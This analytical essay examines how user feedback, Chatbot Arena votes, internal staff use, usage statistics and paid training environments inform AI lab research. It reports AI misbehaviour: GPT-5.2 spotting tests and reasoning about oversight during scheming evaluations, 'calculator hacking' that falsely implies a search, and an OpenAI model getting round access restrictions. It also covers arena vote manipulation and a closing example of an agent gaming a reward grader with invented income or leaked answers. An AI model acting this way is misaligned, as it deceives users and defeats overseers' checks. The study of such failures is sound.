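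Overfitting may be too harsh a word for the training result, however. ArenaHard consists of real questions that its makers selected partly for complexity and problem-solving, and answering them better is useful. Practice at chat was unlikely to add much to the factual knowledge that MMLU tests, so new programming or maths problems from outside the arena would have been a better check. The three copies also learned by imitating example answers, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of the votes from the value of the prompts and answers.

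### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of the criticisms. It said it had published its rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. Cohere had tested nine in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs, and suspect that only some developers knew they could test several versions at once.

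Arena also objected to the claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because of how "open" is defined. In the published paper, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and open-source and open-weight models together received 38.6%. Arena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often, which it said improved the experience for users.

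The sharpest disagreement was over how much a lab gains by testing many versions and publishing the best score. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper is inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the gain depended on how widely the simulated scores varied, and that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived.

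A rough calculation supports Arena if the versions are equally good. Among 27 identical versions, luck alone would put the top scorer about 13 points above the average with 3,000 votes each, or about 22 points with 1,000 votes each. A much larger gain requires real differences in how much voters like the versions. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of one Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Arena thinks it is good that its tests help developers find their best model, but "best" here means the one voters prefer.

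Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena fairly defended its statistics by pointing out that the margins of error overlap, but this also means that a 17-point lead, even with four models in between, may not reflect any difference between two models.

Arena objected that the training experiment measured gains on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so the 112% gain is not a 112% gain in the arena. This is correct, though Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and arena rankings.

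The organisers don't regard training on arena data as cheating. They argue that it helps developers serve the preferences of millions of people, according to *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025). Dominguez-Olmedo proposes publishing all of the data, which would give every lab the same opportunity to train on it. He thinks this would also make people ask whether they care who comes first.

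Arena has since changed some of its rules. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release, and it publishes a list of retired models. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a public model's chance of appearing in a contest rose with its score. That chance is now "typically uniform", though new and leading models get some extra exposure. Singh and colleagues considered it most urgent that labs publish the scores of versions they abandon, but labs still don't have to.

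### The Maverick that nobody could download

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an arena score of 1,417 for Maverick, which put the model in second place. The score came from an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Readers noticed that the experimental version's answers were long and chatty and contained many emojis. LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests and said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd.

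The two versions shared a name and presumably most of their training, so the gap of about thirty places in the rankings suggests how much a lab can gain by tuning for voters. The versions may also have differed in ability, but others couldn't test this on hard problems because Meta never released the experimental one.

Under Arena's current rules, a developer that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two models turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public version.

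### Who votes and on what

Arena's voters are volunteers, and Singh and colleagues think software developers are overrepresented among them. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. The arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long contracts and most codebases. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model could climb the ranking because more voters spoke a language it handled well.

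Some voters may be dishonest. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could identify the model behind an anonymous answer more than 95% of the time, which would let an attacker vote for a favourite whenever it appeared. In their simulations, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. Even fewer could matter for a new model. If it has won half of 1,000 honest votes against equally rated opponents, 50 dishonest votes for it would add about 17 points to its rating. If the model appears in one contest in 20, the attacker would have to go through about 1,000 contests to cast those 50 votes. Arena tries to detect malicious users and limits votes from each internet address, and its terms forbid paying for votes.

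Arena has also built separate contests for particular kinds of work. In Code Arena, which LMArena announced in November 2025, models build whole web applications. Voters can try an application before they choose, so one with a broken button will probably lose votes, though one with a security hole may not. Search is harder to judge. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined about 12,000 votes on models that search the web and found that users preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims.

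Arena's newer Agent Mode was handling 5 million conversation turns a month by about June 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm. As with Composer, people's reactions to longer tasks should reveal more about a model's ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical queries, rather than performance on long tasks with real consequences. This criticism is reasonable for votes on a single answer, but it applies less to contests where voters see whether the finished program works. Arena now measures factual accuracy and performance on agent tasks as well as preference.

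### Can votes still separate the strongest models?

In September 2025, LMArena was collecting more than 2 million votes a month, enough to detect very small differences in users' preferences between models. But a large difference in ability can produce a small difference in votes, because most prompts don't test that ability.

Suppose 5% of prompts are hard, and model X wins 80% of the votes on those. On the other 95%, both models answer well and voters split evenly. X then wins 51.5% of all votes (0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 50%), a lead of about 10 rating points. If the rival's slightly more pleasant manner wins it 52% of the votes on easy prompts, X's total drops to 49.6%, and the weaker model ranks higher. Counting just the hard prompts would correct this, but only where voters can recognise a correct answer.

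An overall arena rank is good evidence of which model the site's visitors prefer and can probably identify a model that is clearly worse, but it is weak evidence of which of two leading models can do harder work. Style control helps, but the rank still depends on voters' impressions rather than on checks of whether the answers are correct.

There is also little evidence that arena data make models more capable. LMArena says developers learn which phrasing sounds more helpful, which coding output people prefer and what tone feels more human. Code preferences might improve a model's programming, but phrasing and tone mostly affect how much people like it. Singh and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a direct test and found a large gain on arena prompts and none on the exam. They used a small model, so a frontier lab with far more data might get a different result. No lab appears to have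 published a comparison showing that arena votes raised a frontier model's scores on hard problems with checkable answers.

A well-funded lab with no outside users would lose its Arena rank and private tests, but it could still download the conversations and votes that Arena publishes. It could also pay several thousand people to compare its models in blind tests. The hardest part to copy would be the supply of prompts from people who bring their own questions.

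## Which failures does public use reveal, and can a lab's own use reveal them first?

People who ask a model their own questions also run into faults that its developers didn't think to look for. They can report these faults even if they are poor judges of difficult work, but a lab's own staff and agents might find them first.

### Why tests miss failures

Suppose a model fails in one conversation out of 100,000, at random. The chance that n tests all miss the failure is

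(1 − 1/100,000)^n ≈ exp(−n/100,000)

If a failure occurs in about 1 in 100,000 conversations, a lab that runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing it. The lab would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After release, a product with 300 million conversations a day would produce the failure about 3,000 times a day.

Real failures are seldom so evenly spread. Suppose instead that the model fails in one of every 100 conversations in a certain language, and that one conversation in 1,000 is in that language. The overall rate is still one in 100,000. A tester who worked in that language would have a 95% chance of seeing the failure within 300 conversations, but staff who never used it could make millions of requests without seeing the failure. Meta's companion model had a fault like this, often answering Hindi speakers in English. A lab could find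 such faults with few tests if it knew where to look, so the variety of public users may matter more than their number.

Most tests are also much shorter than real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which a test of a single answer can't reveal.

A model may also behave differently when a setting looks artificial. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own sessions and decide whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A model that recognises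 a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but in tests for scheming and reward hacking, GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process in 62–76% of sessions, compared with 0.12% in real use.

### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. They take a conversation with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool. The share of bad answers is the forecast. Once the model is public, GPT-5 Thinking grades real conversations in the same way, so OpenAI can measure how wrong the forecast was.

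The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of forecasting accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others, and a forecast can rank them correctly while missing what has changed.

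The method did detect large changes, however. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, was close to chance, with 7 of 13 correct.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release. Overall, the replay was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates had hardly changed, so that assumption was hard to improve on. The replay was closer to the real rate in 8 of the 11 categories with larger changes.

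Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame this mainly on differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

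Calculator hacking is also their best evidence that replay can uncover a new type of failure. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later check showed that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. But this is only one example, and the failure was fairly common. A million replayed conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

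OpenAI also searches past conversations for failures it hasn't yet named. It has models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong. OpenAI reports that these conversations are about twice as likely to contain a breach of its rules for model behaviour. It uses mood only to choose which conversations to inspect and doesn't reward the model for improving it, which avoids the mistake it made with GPT-4o.

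A lab without users would have no conversations of its own to replay, but it could use conversations collected by others. When Williams and colleagues used the older conversations in WildChat, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The loss of accuracy is moderate, but WildChat exists only because members of the public talked to ChatGPT.

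These forecasts concern misbehaviour rather than skill, but OpenAI says the technique could simulate any property of a model in use, which would include how often it solves a user's problem. A lab could then look for hard requests its new model still gets wrong, but it would need a grader able to recognise the right answer.

### When staff find the failure first

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model kept trying where earlier ones had given up, and sometimes got round restrictions on what it could reach. OpenAI's tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of judging each action separately. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the incidents and found that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted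 actions. After that, it restored limited access.

The public did not help find these failures. One of the repairs also made the model more capable, because OpenAI trained it to remember its instructions for longer, and a model that forgets them after several hours can't finish a hard project. OpenAI says that better results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in later use, but it gives no figures. At least one incident happened during an internal evaluation, so everyday staff work did not reveal all of the failures.

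Internal use can also be very large. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. At that volume, a failure affecting one decision in 100,000 would occur about 10,000 times a month.

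But a billion decisions by agents inside one company cover far fewer situations than a billion conversations with the public. The agents work on related projects with the same tools, so they will run into some problems constantly and others never.

Someone also has to notice the failure. A second system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. If the automated reviewers don't recognise a new kind of mistake, adding more agents won't help. A customer can tell that something is wrong without such a system when their program stops working.

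Full records don't guarantee quick discovery either. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour in training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI discovered an 18 July incident only on 9 August and took ten days to find another, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

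### Claude Code before and after launch

Anthropic's engineers used Claude Code, its coding agent, for months before customers could. The agent's creator, Boris Cherny, released it to colleagues in November 2024. About 20% of the engineering team used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Claude Code is built*. Cherny said in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked him whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

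Anthropic staff debated whether to release Claude Code, because they thought keeping it private might give the company an advantage over its rivals. So at least some of them thought a private tool might be worth more than the revenue and anything else a public launch would bring in.

Anthropic's technical employees kept using Claude Code heavily after the launch. Cat Wu, who works on it, estimated in Every's *Transcript* that 70% or 80% of them used it every day. The company calls this "ant fooding", a play on "dogfooding", the software industry's word for using one's own product. Claude Code has probably had more expert attention from its makers than almost any other product.

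Users still ran into faults that the staff had missed. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to the software around the model that lowered the quality of the model's work. One altered how much the model reasoned by default. Another told it to be less wordy, which made its code worse. A third was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour, but a bug made the software keep clearing it at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive, according to the postmortem that Willison (2026) quotes.

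Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use initially reproduced the problems. The bug in idle sessions had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. According to ice-ice-bear (2026), a blog that summarises the postmortem, Anthropic overlooked the bug because an internal experiment confused the evidence, a separate change to the display hid the bug in most sessions, and employees' use didn't reproduce the conditions that triggered it. Employees can therefore miss a fault because they are running a slightly different product from the one customers have.

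Public use revealed faults in Claude Code, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the model's weights had not changed. Fixing the faults restored the quality customers had lost without making the model more capable than before. The fix was also slow to follow the complaints. The idle-session bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April, and a test that paused a session for an hour and then continued it for several turns might have caught it before release.

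### What staff use includes and leaves out

A lab can't learn how beginners would use its product from its own employees' use. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work.

Their work also covers a small part of what people do with a general chatbot. Anthropic counted more than 3,000 kinds of work task on Claude.ai, and the ten most common accounted for only 24% of conversations. In another analysis, Anthropic found that the United States, where it is based, generated 21.6% of use worldwide. An AI company's staff may speak dozens of languages, but few of them have done jobs such as running a pharmacy in any of those languages.

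A lab's own use also lacks hostile users. The lab can assign people to attack its model, but the public includes many more attackers, with more time and different aims. Simulated users could fill some of these gaps if they behaved enough like real ones.

For long technical tasks, however, internal use gives a lab much better records. In their main study of ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues had to leave out business customers, people who had opted out and any conversation with an attached file. They also studied about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used Codex, its coding agent, and there they had the complete code as it stood at the time.

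They also used the records to replay tasks that depend on files and other software. Because the new model can't safely repeat those tasks on live systems, a second model simulates the tools' responses. To test the simulation, GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated sessions and picked the one it judged to be real. When the simulator had no extra information, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected by chance. Few outside customers would let a lab keep and reuse all of that material.

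Internal use also concentrates on tasks that help build the next model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR found in November 2026, after reviewing internal data, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. If an agent keeps failing at part of that research, the people it delays can often fix it themselves. But Anthropic can also learn from millions of outside conversations, so its speed doesn't show how fast a lab without customers would progress.

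### Letting some people in early

After using a model internally, a lab can give it to selected outsiders before a full launch. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that Anthropic limited the first Claude to users it had approved, then opened Claude 2 to the general public in July 2023. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has since similarly tested new tools on technical customers through Claude Code before offering them more widely.

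Even a modest group of testers can find fairly rare failures. If 1,000 testers each have 20 conversations a day for two weeks, they produce 280,000 conversations. If failures occur at random in one in 100,000 conversations, the testers have about a 94% chance of seeing at least one.

But if all 1,000 are programmers, they will almost certainly miss a fault that appears only when a pharmacist asks about combining two medicines. Suppose that fault appears in one in 1,000 pharmacists' conversations. Fifty pharmacists testing at the same rate would have 14,000 conversations and see the fault about 14 times, and some would know enough to recognise it.

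The imaginary lab with no outside users could pay those 50 pharmacists, but it would first have to realise that it needed them. After a public release, some of them would start using the model on their own.

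## How do usage statistics and product goals steer research?

When pharmacists start using a model on their own, the lab's staff can't find out by reading conversations. People on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and many were private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore have models sort conversations and count the results. Researchers can see from the counts what people want, but there is better evidence that the counts have changed safety work than that they have changed what labs train models to do.

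### Counting conversations without reading them

Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this purpose and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Suppose the owner of the only bakery in a village of 100 people asks Claude whether she can deduct a new oven from her taxes. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process that would treat her conversation as follows:

1. A model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details. It might write "understand tax deductions for business equipment". Ordinary code records simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
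2. A second model turns that answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means groups similar conversations. It assigns each one to the nearest of several central points, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats.
4. Another model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
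5. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
6. A final model reads the summaries and removes any that contain private information, including details that could identify a small village or a 15-person business.

An analyst would see a group called something like "Explain tax deductions for small businesses" and its share of all conversations, but nothing about the bakery.

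To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real conversations are probably messier. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a lab can afford to do it often.

Anthropic also checked Clio's output from 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. In 2026 it gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from data it planned to publish. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they identified no users but traced one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that planted chats could make a local copy of Clio reveal medical details from artificial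 conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but too difficult to be worth attempting.

In safety investigations, Anthropic skips the last two steps and can trace results to individual accounts, and a few authorised employees may read conversations it has flagged.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages into a fixed list of categories instead of deriving the categories from the data. They sampled about 1.1 million consumer conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, and GPT-5-mini then assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read the sampled messages. The team checked the model's choices against people's choices on public conversations from WildChat. A fixed list makes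 it easier to follow a category over time, whereas Clio can find kinds of requests that nobody thought to list.

### A guarantee with a number

Both methods rely on models to leave out private details. Google's researchers wanted a guarantee that would hold even if a model ignored its instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can affect what the lab publishes. If two collections differ by one conversation, then for any possible result

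P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two collections swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible. If a certain summary had a 1% chance of appearing without the baker's chat, it would have at most a 1.65% chance with it. Anyone who read the summary would learn very little about whether she had written to the chatbot.

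Urania does this by adding random noise to each group's centre, size and keyword counts. A model chooses up to five keywords from a set list for each sampled conversation, and Urania keeps those with the highest noisy counts in each group. The model that writes the summary receives only those keywords, so it can't repeat a detail from anyone's chat.

The guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person. If the baker had ten chats about her oven, the limit on their combined effect would rise from a factor of 1.65 to about 148 (e^5), which is hardly any protection.

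| Method | What it promises | What it does not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Clio, for research | Analysts see only summaries of groups, after several checks for private details | That the checks catch everything |
| OpenAI's study | No researcher reads a message, and the study reports only totals | A mathematical limit on what the totals reveal |
| Urania | One conversation can change the chance of any published result only by a set factor | The same limit for someone with many conversations, or secrecy from Google itself |

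Results can still be useful under stronger privacy protection. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies Urania to requests for Google's Nano Banana image generator and reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without the privacy guarantee. OpenAI now publishes regular statistics under the name Signals. OpenAI (2026) says these also use differential privacy but gives no value for ε, so readers can't judge how strong the protection is.

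Privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through its tool and found that a badly worded question could lead the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could check the originals. Anthropic withheld the results of one question from a team at Oxford because it strongly suspected the categories were misleading. It also warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. A lab that chose research projects based on such results could spend months on a problem that hardly exists.

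### What people ask for

The table shows how the main uses of ChatGPT changed over about a year. The growth figures in the last column are approximate because they combine the shares reported by Chatterji and colleagues with total daily messages, which rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion.

| Topic | Share in July 2024 | Share a year later | Growth in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 4 times |
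| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 6 times |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 10 times |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 2.4 times |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% | 20 times |

Technical help's share of ChatGPT messages fell by more than half, but the number of such messages more than doubled. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. A research manager who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that programming had become less important.

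Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking still led in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Images and other media reached 7.8% after OpenAI released a new image generator in April. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September and leaves out company accounts and Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

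Claude's users do much more programming. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that coding made up 36% of use on Claude.ai and 44% of API traffic in an earlier edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. In February 2026 coding was still the top use at 35%, according to The Decoder, but it was moving to the API, where Claude Code accounted for a growing share. Use on Claude.ai was also becoming more varied. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations, down from 24% three months earlier.

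In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what they produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and technical work about a sixth. The drop in coding's share since February doesn't mean that demand halved, because the new figures classify outputs instead of tasks. They cover Claude's chat and its general work agent, Cowork, but not Claude Code.

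The dates of a sample also affect the results. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Earlier editions used samples from a single week, so a week in April could have made tax look like a major use of AI. Anthropic now samples conversations every day.

### Popular requests and hard ones

Counting conversations gives a quick explanation the same weight as building an app. In work-related conversations, Anthropic found that building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Building one app therefore uses about as many tokens as 15 explanations.

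A topic's popularity also doesn't measure how often the model fails at it. Suppose 10% of requests are for recipes and the model gets 1% of them wrong, while 1% concern contracts and it gets 30% of those wrong. The contract requests produce three times as many failures, and each failure could do far more harm. To set priorities, a lab needs error rates and some idea of the harm as well as a count of topics.

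A few findings do point to weaknesses. Users rated ChatGPT higher for answering questions than for producing something, such as a report or a program, and an automated measure of satisfaction showed the same pattern. Yet producing things accounted for 56% of work-related messages. Stanford researchers using Anthropic's tool found that people delegated consequential work in more than half of Claude conversations, most often when they wanted professional guidance on matters such as law or money. These results would justify harder tests of finished work and of legal and financial advice, although both studies rely partly on a model to assess the conversations.

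Usage figures miss much of the demand for things models can't yet do, because people soon stop asking for something that never works. The share of ChatGPT messages about images jumped in April 2025 because OpenAI had released a better image generator, so a count from the month before would have understated the demand. This is a serious weakness for frontier research, where the most valuable new ability may be one that hardly anyone has tried to use.

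Other labs can see much of this information. OpenAI lets anyone download the Signals data, and Anthropic publishes the totals behind its studies. A lab with no users could learn from this data that many people want help with contracts, but not how often its own model gets contracts wrong.

### What the numbers have changed

The clearest reports of usage data influencing a lab's work concern safety. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of computer-use sessions. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against accounts that had broken the rules, but they don't specify which safeguards changed.

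Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's classifiers for harmful conversations. A model rated how worrying each conversation was, and Anthropic looked for groups of conversations where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had flagged harmless requests for CV help and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic could use these examples to correct the classifiers, though the paper gives no error rates before and after any correction.

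Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) similarly says that the company used what it learned from malicious operations to strengthen its safeguards. But the company learned this by investigating particular offenders rather than by noticing a trend in what millions of people do.

Evidence about training is weaker. Chatterji and colleagues adapted their categories from a classifier that OpenAI's research teams use to identify which capabilities people are requesting. Those teams evidently track demand, but they could do so without changing their plans. OpenAI says that data volunteered by developers informs its training, but it gives no example. Cursor provides a more specific case. It chose common uses as training tasks for Composer 2, but it hasn't shown that a different mix of tasks would have produced a weaker model.

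### How coding agents became a priority

Coding agents are a good test of whether demand sets the research agenda, because the demand was large and Anthropic recorded it early. Tamkin and colleagues reported in December 2024 that web and mobile development was the largest category on Claude.ai, with more than 10% of conversations. By then, Anthropic's staff had already been using Claude Code for a month. Anthropic may have seen the usage figures before publishing them, but its engineers had an obvious reason to build the tool for themselves.

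Claude Code changed Anthropic's usage statistics after its release to customers. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that most use had been conversation a year earlier, but that long tasks carried out by agents had since become so common that it had to change how it measured use. People also chose stronger models for this work. They used Opus, Anthropic's more powerful line of models, in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. That gave Anthropic a commercial reason to make its best models better at programming.

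The evaluator METR then used about 250,000 Claude Code conversations to study how much time agents save. It had Claude estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, then compared those estimates with how long the tasks took with different models. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. Such a measure could help a lab choose what to improve, but it came long after Anthropic had committed to coding agents.

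Usage figures probably did more to confirm the choice to focus on coding than to cause it. Engineers at an AI company want help with code, programs can check much of the result, and better coding speeds up the company's own research. A lab without customers would have had the same reasons to focus on coding. These reasons apply less strongly to pharmacy or tax advice, so usage data could have more influence on a lab's decisions about those fields.

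### What products take away

Product work can also take researchers and computing power away from projects that might need years to succeed. Meta's team, for example, learned useful lessons about misleading rewards from its companion characters, but spent most of its effort on getting people to return to the characters. It also used a version of Llama 3.1 about a sixth the size of Meta's largest.

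OpenAI staff had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o too flattering and find out what had gone wrong. They might otherwise have spent that time on harder problems.

Answering users takes chips as well as staff. If each of the 2.6 billion messages sent daily in June 2025 required a model to process 2,000 tokens, and the model used 100 billion parameters per token with two operations per parameter, a year's answers would take about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is two fifths of a training run of 10²⁷ operations. These assumptions are illustrative, not OpenAI's figures, and a surge in image generation could push the total much higher.

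But the customers who use those chips also pay for many of them. If ChatGPT brings in enough money to double a lab's supply of chips and uses a third of the new total, the lab still has a third more chips for research than it would have had without the product. Making models cheaper to run for customers can also help research, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts. Products may therefore take more from research in staff attention than in computing power, since a lab can buy chips more easily than it can hire researchers who already know how its models work.

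Product teams also get results quickly. An A/B test can show within a week that users like a new version, while a new training method may look worse than the old one for a year before anyone gets it to work. When both teams ask for the same engineers, the product team has better evidence. A company with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, avoids that competition but also gives up revenue and user feedback. Whether it succeeded or failed, outsiders would struggle to tell which of these factors had mattered most.

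## Can paid experts and purchased training environments replace users?

A lab with no customers can replace much of what users would have supplied by paying experts and buying training environments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also do this despite having many users, which suggests that conversations with the public don't supply everything these labs need.

### What labs buy

The simplest thing a lab can buy is a hard problem with a correct answer. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, experts hired through Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI labs, write medical cases, legal questions and maths problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. Experts also grade answers and write rubrics, which list what good work must contain and give points for each item. A lab can use a rubric to score work that has no single right answer,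 such as a contract or a business plan, and a model can apply it to thousands of attempts without more work from the expert.

Labs also buy simulated workplaces. Startups build copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel for models to practise in, according to Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*. One of them, Fleet, has reached a valuation of $750 million. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies that sell environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites to train its ChatGPT Agent.

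Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and suppliers for Epoch AI, a research institute. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Mechanize says labs pay more for each benchmark task than for each training task because a researcher can learn more from one good test case than a model can from one training task.

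### A month-end task, taken apart

In a hypothetical training environment, an agent has to close a small furniture shop's books for March, using a copy of an accounting program that contains them.

Every attempt begins from the same state. The books show a profit of $20,000, but the expert who wrote the task has planted three faults. The shop's bookkeeper recorded a $4,200 advertising payment twice, although the bank paid it only once. She also left out a $35 bank fee. And a plumber did $1,800 of repairs in March but sent his invoice in April, so the March books omit the cost. The correct profit is $22,365 (20,000 + 4,200 − 35 − 1,800).

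The agent has tools for reading the bank statement, invoices and emails, searching the ledger, and adding or reversing entries. Its instructions are to close March, correct any errors and send the owner a short summary. When it submits its work, a program inspects the ledger and a language model reads the summary, using this rubric:

| Requirement | Points | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the duplicate payment | 30 | Program |
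| Records the bank fee | 10 | Program |
| Records the repairs in March | 30 | Program |
| Leaves every other entry alone | 10 | Program |
| Explains all three corrections to the owner | 20 | Language model |

An agent that misses the plumber's invoice but does everything else right scores 50, because it can't explain a correction it never made.

A cruder scoring program would be easy to cheat. If it checked only whether the ledger's bank balance matched the bank statement, the agent could get full marks without fixing either error. The duplicate payment makes the ledger's balance $4,200 too low and the missing fee makes it $35 too high, so the agent could invent $4,165 of miscellaneous income to make up the difference. It might also find the expected answers in a file on the machine, or write a confident summary that persuades the language model that the agent had checked everything.

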